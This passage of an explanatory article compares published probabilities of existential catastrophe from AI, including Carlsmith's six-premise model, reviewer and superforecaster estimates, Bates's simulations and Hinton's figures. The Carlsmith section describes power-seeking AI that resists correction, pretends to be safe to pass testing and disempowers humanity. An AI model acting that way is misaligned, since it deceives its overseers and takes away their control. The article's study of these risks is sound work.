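Colbourn thought it would be much easier to argue for a figure above 35%, or even 75%, "as things stand". Joshua Blake asked what that meant, since a forecast for AGI invented tomorrow did not seem useful. Colbourn answered that he meant the current level of progress on alignment and governance, or no appreciable change in it, and accepted that no change at all would amount to AGI arriving tomorrow. Geoffrey Miller suggested instead assuming the current level of effort, without significant increases in funding, talent or insight. Miller's condition would give researchers nearly four more decades to make discoveries by 2060, whereas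 Colbourn's assumes they would still know only what they knew in 2022.

The question's wording includes neither condition, only that AGI exists by 2070. Beckstead meant his figures as betting odds, and a bettor would account for any safety effort he expected, so the figures presumably include whatever people will do about the problem, as Ord's did. An entrant who argued for 75% assuming that nothing improves might not have disagreed with a judge who held 15% after allowing for improvement.

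### Colbourn's 90% and Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Colbourn's entry in the 2023 contest, *P(doom|AGI) is high*, put the chance of doom given AGI at about 90%. He borrowed Ord's definition of doom as the loss of the greater part of humanity's potential, but said he pretty much thought of it as everyone being killed.

He argued that safety requires solving several separate problems, and that a method which works on one or two leaves the rest unsolved. In the comments he listed the problems as giving an AI the right objective, making sure it adopts that objective, preventing misuse, and coordinating among many developers. He argued that once AI is more capable than people, any flaw in the solutions is enough for disaster, and that present systems seem safe only because they are weak. He did not expect AI to do the research for us, since people would first need an aligned AI they could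 trust with it. Nearly all of his remaining 10% came from what he called exotic factors, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

A critic replied that listing unsolved problems is not enough. For each one, Colbourn would have to show that failing to solve it would probably be fatal even if people solved the others, and the critic thought he had not done this for any of them. If the four problems were independent, each would need about a 44% chance of causing doom for the total to reach 90%, because the chance of escaping all four would be 0.56⁴, or about 10%. If they were perfectly correlated, each would need a 90% chance. Colbourn replied that it was obvious that nobody had come close to solving any of them. That is a good reason to worry about AGI built soon, but a weaker reason to worry about AGI built in the 2060s. His list also includes misuse, but the prize question covered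 only loss of control, so part of his 90% may fall outside the question.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* instead uses "reference classes", groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and measures how often each kind of event ended badly. When a newly capable species such as humans appeared, it drove an average of about 7% of other species to extinction, though individual estimates ranged from zero to 67%. For recognised threats to humanity such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, the average chance of human extinction was about 0.005%.

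Freitas-Groff's estimates based on earlier inventions that seemed threatening averaged about 4%, even though none of those inventions has wiped out humanity. He avoided an estimate of zero by starting with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard statistical assumption equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next is 0.5/(n + 1), or 5% after nine. He acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

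Combining the classes in different ways gave Freitas-Groff probabilities of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He offered these as priors for people to adjust in light of more specific arguments. His 4% covers only extinction, so it is not comparable to Colbourn's 90% as an answer to the prize question. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, with averages of 16% to 26%. He said that the probability of existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie somewhere between the extinction and control figures. Beckstead's 15% is in that range.

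His dates also differ from those in the prize question. His summary refers to extinction by 2070, while the question required only that AGI exist by then. His calculations cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI, a period that would end in 2095 if such AI arrived in 2045.

Freitas-Groff's entry won one of the two second prizes, worth $37,500, according to Open Philanthropy's announcement. Schukraft said that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much, so the prize does not mean that the judges adopted Freitas-Groff's numbers. Schukraft also said that a contest for the best challenges to the judges' views would naturally favour entries more sceptical of the risk than the judges were.

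### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a conditional claim. They argue that if any group, anywhere, builds artificial superintelligence with methods and an understanding of AI similar to today's, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. Artificial superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humanity at almost every kind of thinking.

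Their condition is narrower than "AGI by 2070", because people might build AGI and stop there, or reach superintelligence decades later by methods they understand far better. Their event is also narrower, because it requires extinction, and they set no date for the condition or the event.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader of the book is 98% sure of its claim, gives a 50% chance to someone building superintelligence with methods like today's, and puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% if nobody does. The reader's unconditional probability of extinction from AI is then 49% + 2.5%, or about 52%. If the reader came to expect an effective worldwide ban and lowered the 50% to 10%, the total would fall to about 14%, even with the 98% unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares call for such a ban and can consistently think it might succeed. The more likely they think it is to succeed, the further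 their unconditional probability falls below their conditional one.

The same reader's estimate might not have reached the Future Fund's highest threshold, the 75% needed for $1.5 million. If AGI by 2070 had a 70% chance of leading to superintelligence built by today's methods, and a 10% risk of existential catastrophe otherwise, the answer to the prize question would be 68.6% + 3%, or about 72%.

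Colbourn drew the same distinction about his own 90%. He was campaigning for a global moratorium, and he wrote in reply to a critic of *P(doom|AGI) is high*, "I'm actually reasonably optimistic that we can just stop building AGI". If a moratorium held and everyone were alive in 2100, that would not show that his 90% had been too high or that the book's title was false, because both are conditional on AI that nobody would have built.

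## Joe Carlsmith's six-premise calculation for 2070

The prize contests told entrants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had earlier estimated the probability that advanced AI would arrive as the first step of his argument, so his result is unconditional. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

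Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and it models the world well enough to predict what it would gain from having power over people. Such a system has a reason to seek power whatever its objective, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any plan. If the objective is wrong, the system will try to stop people from correcting it.

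All six premises are about what happens by 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each one assuming that the earlier premises are true, which is why he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
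| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

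The 65% came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He did not argue for the number in his report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave 80% to strong incentives because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do that work without amounting to an agent.

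He was least sure about the difficulty of alignment. He expected it to be very hard to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems by their behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities and surroundings as well as its aims. Testing should also expose many dangerous systems before deployment. Some might still pass by pretending to be safe, and competition might push developers to deploy others despite known risks.

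If alignment does prove that hard, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that failures would cause over $1 trillion in damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Smaller failures would probably come first and give people a chance to react, but he expected the least careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. He put the chance that damage on that scale would lead to the disempowerment of humanity at only 40%, since frightened people might still regain control through recalls, regulation or international bans. He admitted that he had not thought much about the last premise.

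Warnings, regulation and public alarm therefore already lower the 5%. Like Ord's 1 in 10, it is not a business-as-usual figure.

### The same view as 5%, 8% or 10%

Leaving out the first premise and multiplying the probabilities of the other five gives 7.9%, Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. Leaving out the incentives premise as well gives 9.9%, the risk if the systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. Both figures come from the same estimates as his 5% for all six premises. Someone who is sure that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and agrees with his other estimates, would put the risk at about 8%.

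The prize question assumed that someone had developed AGI, so the 10% is closer to an answer than the 8%. It still doesn't fully answer the question, because Carlsmith counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, while the contests set no deadline for the catastrophe. He wrote that using later dates, or conditioning on sufficiently advanced systems being developed, would raise his numbers.

Beckstead's 15% estimate for the Future Fund is conditional. Converted to an unconditional figure, it is about 6%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Some of the remaining difference comes from catastrophes after 2070, which only Beckstead's estimate includes.

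### Routes and dates outside the calculation

The 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith called it a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He would have added "a percentage point or two" for such cases, bringing the total to 6% or 7%. That total still excludes catastrophes after 2070, those in which AI gives the wrong people power, and those in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power.

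Carlsmith described the estimate as unstable. His lowest figures for the premises gave about 1% and his highest about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Alex Bates, who later analyzed the model, could find no new set of premises behind the revision to above 10%. Several changes would have been enough. Raising only the disempowerment premise from 40% to 80% would double the total, as would raising both 40% figures to about 57%. Carlsmith had told a reviewer that he was considering revising the disempowerment premise, because a world where AI causes a trillion dollars of damage may also be one where it can take over completely.

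Without Carlsmith's updated probability that APS systems would become feasible, readers can't convert the new figure into a conditional one. If he still gave 65%, an unconditional 10% implies a conditional risk of about 15%. If he now gave 90%, it implies about 11%, and much of the rise would come from his expecting faster progress in AI, with a smaller change in how dangerous he thought it.

### Twelve reviewers

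Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) published these reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and added later ones, for a total of twelve. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The third and fourth columns of this table show products of each reviewer's own figures for the premises.

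| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 if they are | Product of all premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 90% | 77% | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 57% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 46% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
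| David Wallace | 10% | 17% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Soares used a three-premise version of the argument. Wallace gave no probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so his row uses 100%. The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave an overall estimate below 0.001% but left out one premise.

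Wallace and the software engineer both gave an unconditional estimate of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but thought them dangerous if they were. The engineer was almost sure they would be feasible but thought people would very probably prevent serious failures. If APS systems are assumed to be feasible by 2070, Wallace's estimate rises to about 17%, while the engineer's stays close to 2%. Wallace's unconditional estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's 5%, but his conditional estimate is about twice Carlsmith's 8%.

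Most of the reviewers' overall estimates match the products of their premise probabilities, probably because they got them by multiplying. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was one of two reviewers who worried that dividing an argument into stages makes the answer too low. The choice of event can also change the estimate a lot. Lifland's overall estimate equals his product, but he gave 35% to 40% when asked about an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

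### The superforecasters' 1% and 6%

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a larger exercise, putting the premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made final updates in May. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their median answers with Carlsmith's own from 2021.

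| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Their figures imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. They disagreed with him much more about what would happen next. They thought humanity would almost certainly contain the problem, and they gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%. Carlsmith regarded that last question as largely ethical, where a good forecasting record is less of a reason to defer. Replacing their 40%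 with his 95% would raise the product of their six probabilities to 0.5%.

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product. They may have failed to take the earlier premises fully into account when they judged the later ones. But multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when every forecaster is consistent. For example, if one person gives two premises 20% and 80%, another gives them 80% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%, their products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

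The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. A journalist could fairly report either 1% or 6% as "the superforecasters' risk of AI catastrophe". Multiplying 40% by 6% gives an unconditional probability of 2.4%. This is higher than 1%, as expected, because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and does not require all six premises. Their 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are compatible because the two terms are defined differently, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions could justify so wide a gap.

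Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly in response to the forecasters. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, was unsure how well the forecasters' record applies to questions about events decades away, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had given the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to making almost any event look improbable by listing many stages that must come first, assigning each a moderate probability, and multiplying. His example, which Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) discusses, was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the other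 two was 25% by Silver's numbers but about 75% according to prediction markets. Yudkowsky thought Silver had not imagined how different Trump's prospects would look after months of victories.

An example with invented numbers shows the error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies handle AI incompetently. A catastrophe requires three failures, and each happens 90% of the time if they are incompetent and 10% of the time if they are competent. Each failure has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true chance of all three is about 36%, or 50% × 82% × 89%, because each failure is evidence of incompetence and so makes the next one more likely.

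Carlsmith discussed this danger in his report, along with people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises (feasible systems, hard alignment, catastrophe) and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, worried that the structure of Carlsmith's argument had produced its 5% estimate. Soares observed that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put every premise near 50%, which gives 1 in 64 (about 1.5%) for six premises and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own figures for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. When he quickly estimated all six, he got 69%, and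 he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on six things all happening. He believed that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and that any of several failures is enough for catastrophe. As an illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

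Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether all three are necessary. People might survive with 15 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem were easy enough. If humanity had a 40% chance (an invented figure) of surviving when at least one of the three was missing, its total chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 40%, or about 54%.

He thought some claims do need many things to be true, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. An author has to find the divisions that an argument contains, and merging premises can hide how much it requires. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for this argument, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He agreed that a common cause, such as general incompetence or very rapid progress, could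 link the premises, but he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives.

Carlsmith also doubted that routes outside his premises made up close to half of the total risk. Even if they did make up half, his 5% would only become 10%, so missing routes cannot explain most of the gap between his estimate and 77%. The two men disagree about the premises themselves. Carlsmith expected years of useful experience with weaker systems, and thought an AI disaster that killed millions might lead to research bans and threats of war against anyone who continued. Soares expected few such warnings, because he thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He predicted that people would waste any warning they got, as he believed they had wasted the warning from Covid.

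He later gave a deliberately simplified version of his reasoning in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022). It lists many things that must go right in the world at large, in alignment research and inside the leading AI company, and puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% "in our lifetimes", a looser horizon than 2070. He accepted that his list invited the opposite fallacy, in which enough hurdles make survival look impossible. But because the hurdles are correlated, he argued, adding more could not lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. One commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list omitted a premise the argument needs, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

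### Allowing for a flawed model

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether Carlsmith's model is a good one, and its 5% estimate can't settle that. *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, gives a formula that accounts for this doubt. It averages the model's estimate with the risk if the model is unsound, weighted by the probabilities that the model is sound and unsound.

The 5% already allows for each premise being false, so a false premise does not make the model unsound. The model is unsound if it omits a major route to catastrophe, if its probabilities ignore strong correlations, or if AI systems turn out to be nothing like agents with objectives. The first two errors make 5% too low, and the third probably makes it too high. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave some probability to the chance that this whole way of thinking about AI is misguided.

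Suppose a reader is 60% confident that the model, which puts the risk at 5%, is sound. She gives a 20% chance that it missed something that raises the risk to 25%, and a 20% chance that its picture of AI is so wrong that the risk is only 1%. Her overall estimate is 3% + 5% + 0.2%, or 8.2%. A second reader is also 60% confident in the model, but he gives 5% to the missed danger and 35% to the mistaken picture of AI. His overall estimate is 3% + 1.25% + 0.35%, or 4.6%. Her estimate is nearly twice his because they disagree about how the model is likely to be wrong.

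Applying the formula to Carlsmith's published 5% may correct for the same doubt twice. Carlsmith wrote that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI. He had tried, "hazily", to allow for both when choosing his probabilities. The 5% is therefore partly a calculation and partly an overall judgement, and nobody can say what it would have been without those adjustments.

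### Bates and the typical result

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, though he was unsure of all of them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a Future Fund contest entry first posted under the name Froolow, the health economist Alex Bates argued that using a range of probabilities for each premise changes the answer. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises adapted to the contest question, so his results are conditional on AGI and have no deadline for the catastrophe.

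Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The method came from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The typical result was 1.6%, whereas multiplying a typical answer to each question had given 18.7%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance that it is very high.

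The lopsided pattern comes from multiplication. If two premises each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, because one low number is enough to make a product small. Their average is 25%, the same result as ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 50% by 50%.

Rheingans-Yoo objected in the comments on the essay that a person deciding how to bet should use the average probability, and gave an example of two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with even odds on which. The chance that both land heads is either 1% or 49%, so a bettor should treat it as 25%. Bates's preferred summary, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 9% and would lead the bettor to turn down profitable bets. Spreading out the uncertainty barely changed the betting probability in Bates's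 own analysis. The plain average of his simulated results was 9.65%, compared with 9.74% from multiplying the average answers to each question.

Mixing answers from different people causes a separate problem. Another commenter imagined Aida, who gives 10% to each of six premises, and Bjorn, who gives 99% to each. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should estimate about 47%, but Bates's method gives about 0.4% because it combines their answers premise by premise, as if each were right about a few premises and wrong about the rest. People who are optimistic about one premise are often optimistic about the others. Bates called this the strongest argument against his method as applied to AI. When he kept each respondent's answers together, the average rose from 9.65% to about 17%, close to Beckstead's 15%.

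The typical result also depended heavily on a few very low answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the spread of results, which he thought should change what people do. He gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If a bad electrician did the wiring, the chance is 50%, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then sell the house or stop worrying. Bates wanted funders to do the equivalent for AI, above all by studying whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. But until the owner knows who did the wiring, a fair insurance premium still has to cover a 10% risk.

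## Geoffrey Hinton's figures before and after weighing other experts' views

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given both his own estimate of the risk from AI and a lower one that accounts for other people's views. In a question-and-answer session posted in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, he said he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%", but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was 10% to 20%.

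Hinton's figure before weighing other experts' views is his independent impression, and his figure afterward is his all-things-considered credence. Aird (2021) points out in *Independent impressions* that an independent impression can take into account other people's reasons for a belief, but not the mere fact that they hold it. If a colleague convinced Hinton with an argument that advanced AI will be easy to control, and he lowered his estimate from 50% to 40%, the 40% would still be an independent impression. If he found the argument weak but lowered his estimate anyway because the colleague is usually right, the 40% would belong to his all-things-considered view. An all-things-considered view also allows for errors in a person's own model, like the ones that might affect Carlsmith's 5%.

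Hinton lowered his estimate from 50% to 15% after weighing other experts' views. If he did this by averaging, he gave his own estimate at most 30% of the weight, and that much only if every other expert put the risk at zero.

### The same range for different events

When Hinton gave the two figures in 2024, he set no time horizon for either and called the event only "the risk". People who quote the remark add "of the existential threat" in brackets. He has repeated the lower range several times since, each time with a different event or time horizon.

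| Occasion | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR session, June 2024 | Over 50%, or 10% to 20% allowing for others' views | "The risk" | None |
| BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction, in press reports | Thirty years, in press reports |
| CBS, April 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI takes control from people | None |
| BBC *Newsnight*, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | Apparently ten years |

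In the radio answer that ZME Science quotes, Hinton gives only the range. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives his figure as the chance of human extinction within three decades. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported the CBS figure as the chance of AI "eventually" taking control, which people might survive. Hinton called that estimate "just a wild guess". According to Fortune, he also said in the CBS interview that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, but he did not give that as a date for a takeover.

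Hinton gave the *Newsnight* interview on 9 September 2026, just after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Hinton said that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The economist Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes him as also saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that Hinton thought it would be silly to say 1%. He had once expected the danger to be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less. This account wrongly credits Hubinger's figure to his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned.

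The same percentage can therefore reflect greater worry if it covers a shorter period. If Hinton's 10% covered thirty years in 2024 and ten years in 2026, the average annual risk tripled, from about 0.35% to about 1.05%. But he did not say that the 10% applied to the ten-year period. He was judging someone else's estimate, which he could find reasonable without sharing it.

### Where the distinction comes from

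The terms come from *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about reasoning. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment there by a reader, Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted name for a person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Hal Finney then wrote a post about this.

Few people used the distinction until about 2017, when Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, applied it in several posts. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis, writing about intellectual modesty, separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". Claire Zabel pointed out that the two pairs of terms matched, according to the EA Forum entry.

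### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers were meanwhile debating whether people in Hinton's position should change their minds. They call this the problem of peer disagreement. A peer is someone who is as well informed as you are and as good at judging the question.

David Christensen gives a much-discussed example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and consider $45 about equally likely. She can't use her own calculation to dismiss her friend's answer, because that calculation is what they disagree about.

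Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He thinks that when you and a friend disagree about a question, you should be only as confident that you are right as you would have been if someone had told you about the disagreement before you considered the question. Between peers, that is 50%. Otherwise, two friends could watch a series of close horse races, and one of them could side with herself at each disagreement and conclude that she had the better eyesight, without ever checking a result.

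On this view, Hinton was right to lower his estimate substantially, provided he regards the less worried experts as his peers. Elga adds a qualification that might justify a smaller reduction. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side has to regard the other as equally likely to be right. Similarly, Hinton and some of his critics also disagree about whether language models understand what they write. If he thinks a critic is wrong about that, he has a reason to give less weight to the critic's opinion of the risk.

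Thomas Kelly, Elga's colleague at Princeton, argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that someone who has assessed the evidence correctly need not change their view just because a peer has assessed it badly. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is itself some evidence, but he thinks it should add to the original evidence, not replace it. He objects that giving a peer's view equal weight lets people become reasonable too easily. If the evidence supports 5% and two people hold 50% and 70%, meeting at 60% does not make either of them reasonable.

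Kelly would have Hinton re-examine the arguments. If they support a risk above 50%, Hinton should probably have stayed well above 20%, and if they don't, his private figure was too high before he consulted anyone. But Hinton can't easily tell which is true, since an expert who had misread the evidence could feel just as confident as one who had read it correctly. That is a good reason to move at least some of the way towards other informed people's views when the evidence is thin and nobody has a record of successful predictions.

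Kelly also accepts that if enough people reach the same view independently, their opinions can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence. How far Hinton should adjust his estimate therefore depends partly on how many of his colleagues formed their opinions without deferring to one another.

Hinton also has to know what the other experts believe. In the METR session he put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says this is far too high. Whether such a mistake matters depends on how the opinions are combined. If three people give probabilities of 50%, 5% and 95%, changing the 95% to 99.999% raises their average from 50% to about 52%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the method Bates preferred, the same change raises the result from 50% to about 95%.

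### Counting an opinion twice

Pooling adjusted figures causes problems. In this invented example, three experts privately put the risk at 50%, 10% and 5%. The last two columns show what they report if all three adopt the group's average, and if only the first expert does.

| | Private figure | Report if all three average | Report if only the first averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 22% | 22% |
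| Second expert | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Third expert | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| Average | 22% | 22% | 12% |

If all three experts adjust, they all give 22%, and the average stays the same. But a reader who sees only the adjusted figures won't know that the experts' own reasoning led them to figures that differ by a factor of ten, and is likely to trust the 22% far more than is warranted.

A reader may also treat each report as new evidence. Suppose he starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and assumes that each expert also started there and then separately found evidence that raised the estimate to 22%. Each report multiplies his odds by about 5.3, so after three reports he puts the risk at about 88%. If the experts did start at 5% and find separate evidence, the same calculation with their private figures would give 68%. The first expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 19, the second's multiplies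 them by about 2.1, and the third found nothing that changed the estimate. The reader's figure is 20 percentage points too high because each report already took the other experts' views into account.

The last column shows a different error. When only the most worried expert adjusts, the average falls from 22% to 12%. Her private opinion now has one ninth of the weight instead of a third, because she gave it a third of the weight in her report and the reader then gave that report a third of the weight in the pool. The other two opinions count once in their own reports and again in hers. If Hinton answered a survey with 15% and less worried colleagues answered with their private figures, the survey would understate the group's average in the same way.

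Real agreement between experts is hard to interpret when one expert's estimate draws on the others' opinions. On CBS, Hinton said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk about the 10% to 20%. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hinton among the influential people who had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and Semafor reported in a headline that he had reaffirmed the warning. But Hinton had described his range as a blend of the opinions of everyone he knew. Since it partly consists of AI researchers' views, it can't count as separate confirmation of them. Hubinger wrote that he "personally" put the risk above 10%, which might mean that he had set aside other people's views, or only that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

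A better procedure is to collect each expert's estimate before they see anyone else's, pool the estimates once, and then let experts adopt the result if they want to. Good Judgment had its superforecasters answer alone before they debated Carlsmith's premises. Pooling forecasts from AI systems requires similar care, since the systems may have learned from the same published estimates.

### Figures of an unstated kind

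Most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe don't say whether they have adjusted it for other people's views. Someone who had heard only Hinton's 10% to 20% would not know that his own reasoning led him above 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes his "more than 50 percent" but omits the lower range that followed. The page accurately introduces the figure as a personal estimate, but places it next to a 20% from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, without indicating whether Bengio had allowed for other people's opinions.

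If a speaker gives an estimate without saying whether it accounts for other experts' views, it is stronger evidence of what they are prepared to defend in public than of what their own reasoning led them to believe. Accounting for those views normally moves an estimate towards the opinions of the speaker's colleagues. A public estimate far above theirs therefore suggests a private one at least as high, while an estimate close to theirs could come from almost any private view. Several similar estimates from people who talk to one another may provide little more evidence than one.

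For some purposes, the difference between Hinton's two figures hardly matters. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science", Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which he said that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. A passenger would also refuse at 50%, so either figure would support his warning.

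Hinton's figures of "more than 50%" in 2024 and 10% in 2026 don't necessarily show that he became much less worried. The 10% could be a new, much lower private estimate, the bottom of his earlier range after adjusting for other experts' views, or just a judgement that Hubinger's number was defensible. A sharp fall in his private estimate is the least likely of these, because Hinton said in the same interview that the danger had come closer.

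## Paul Christiano's set of probabilities for different outcomes

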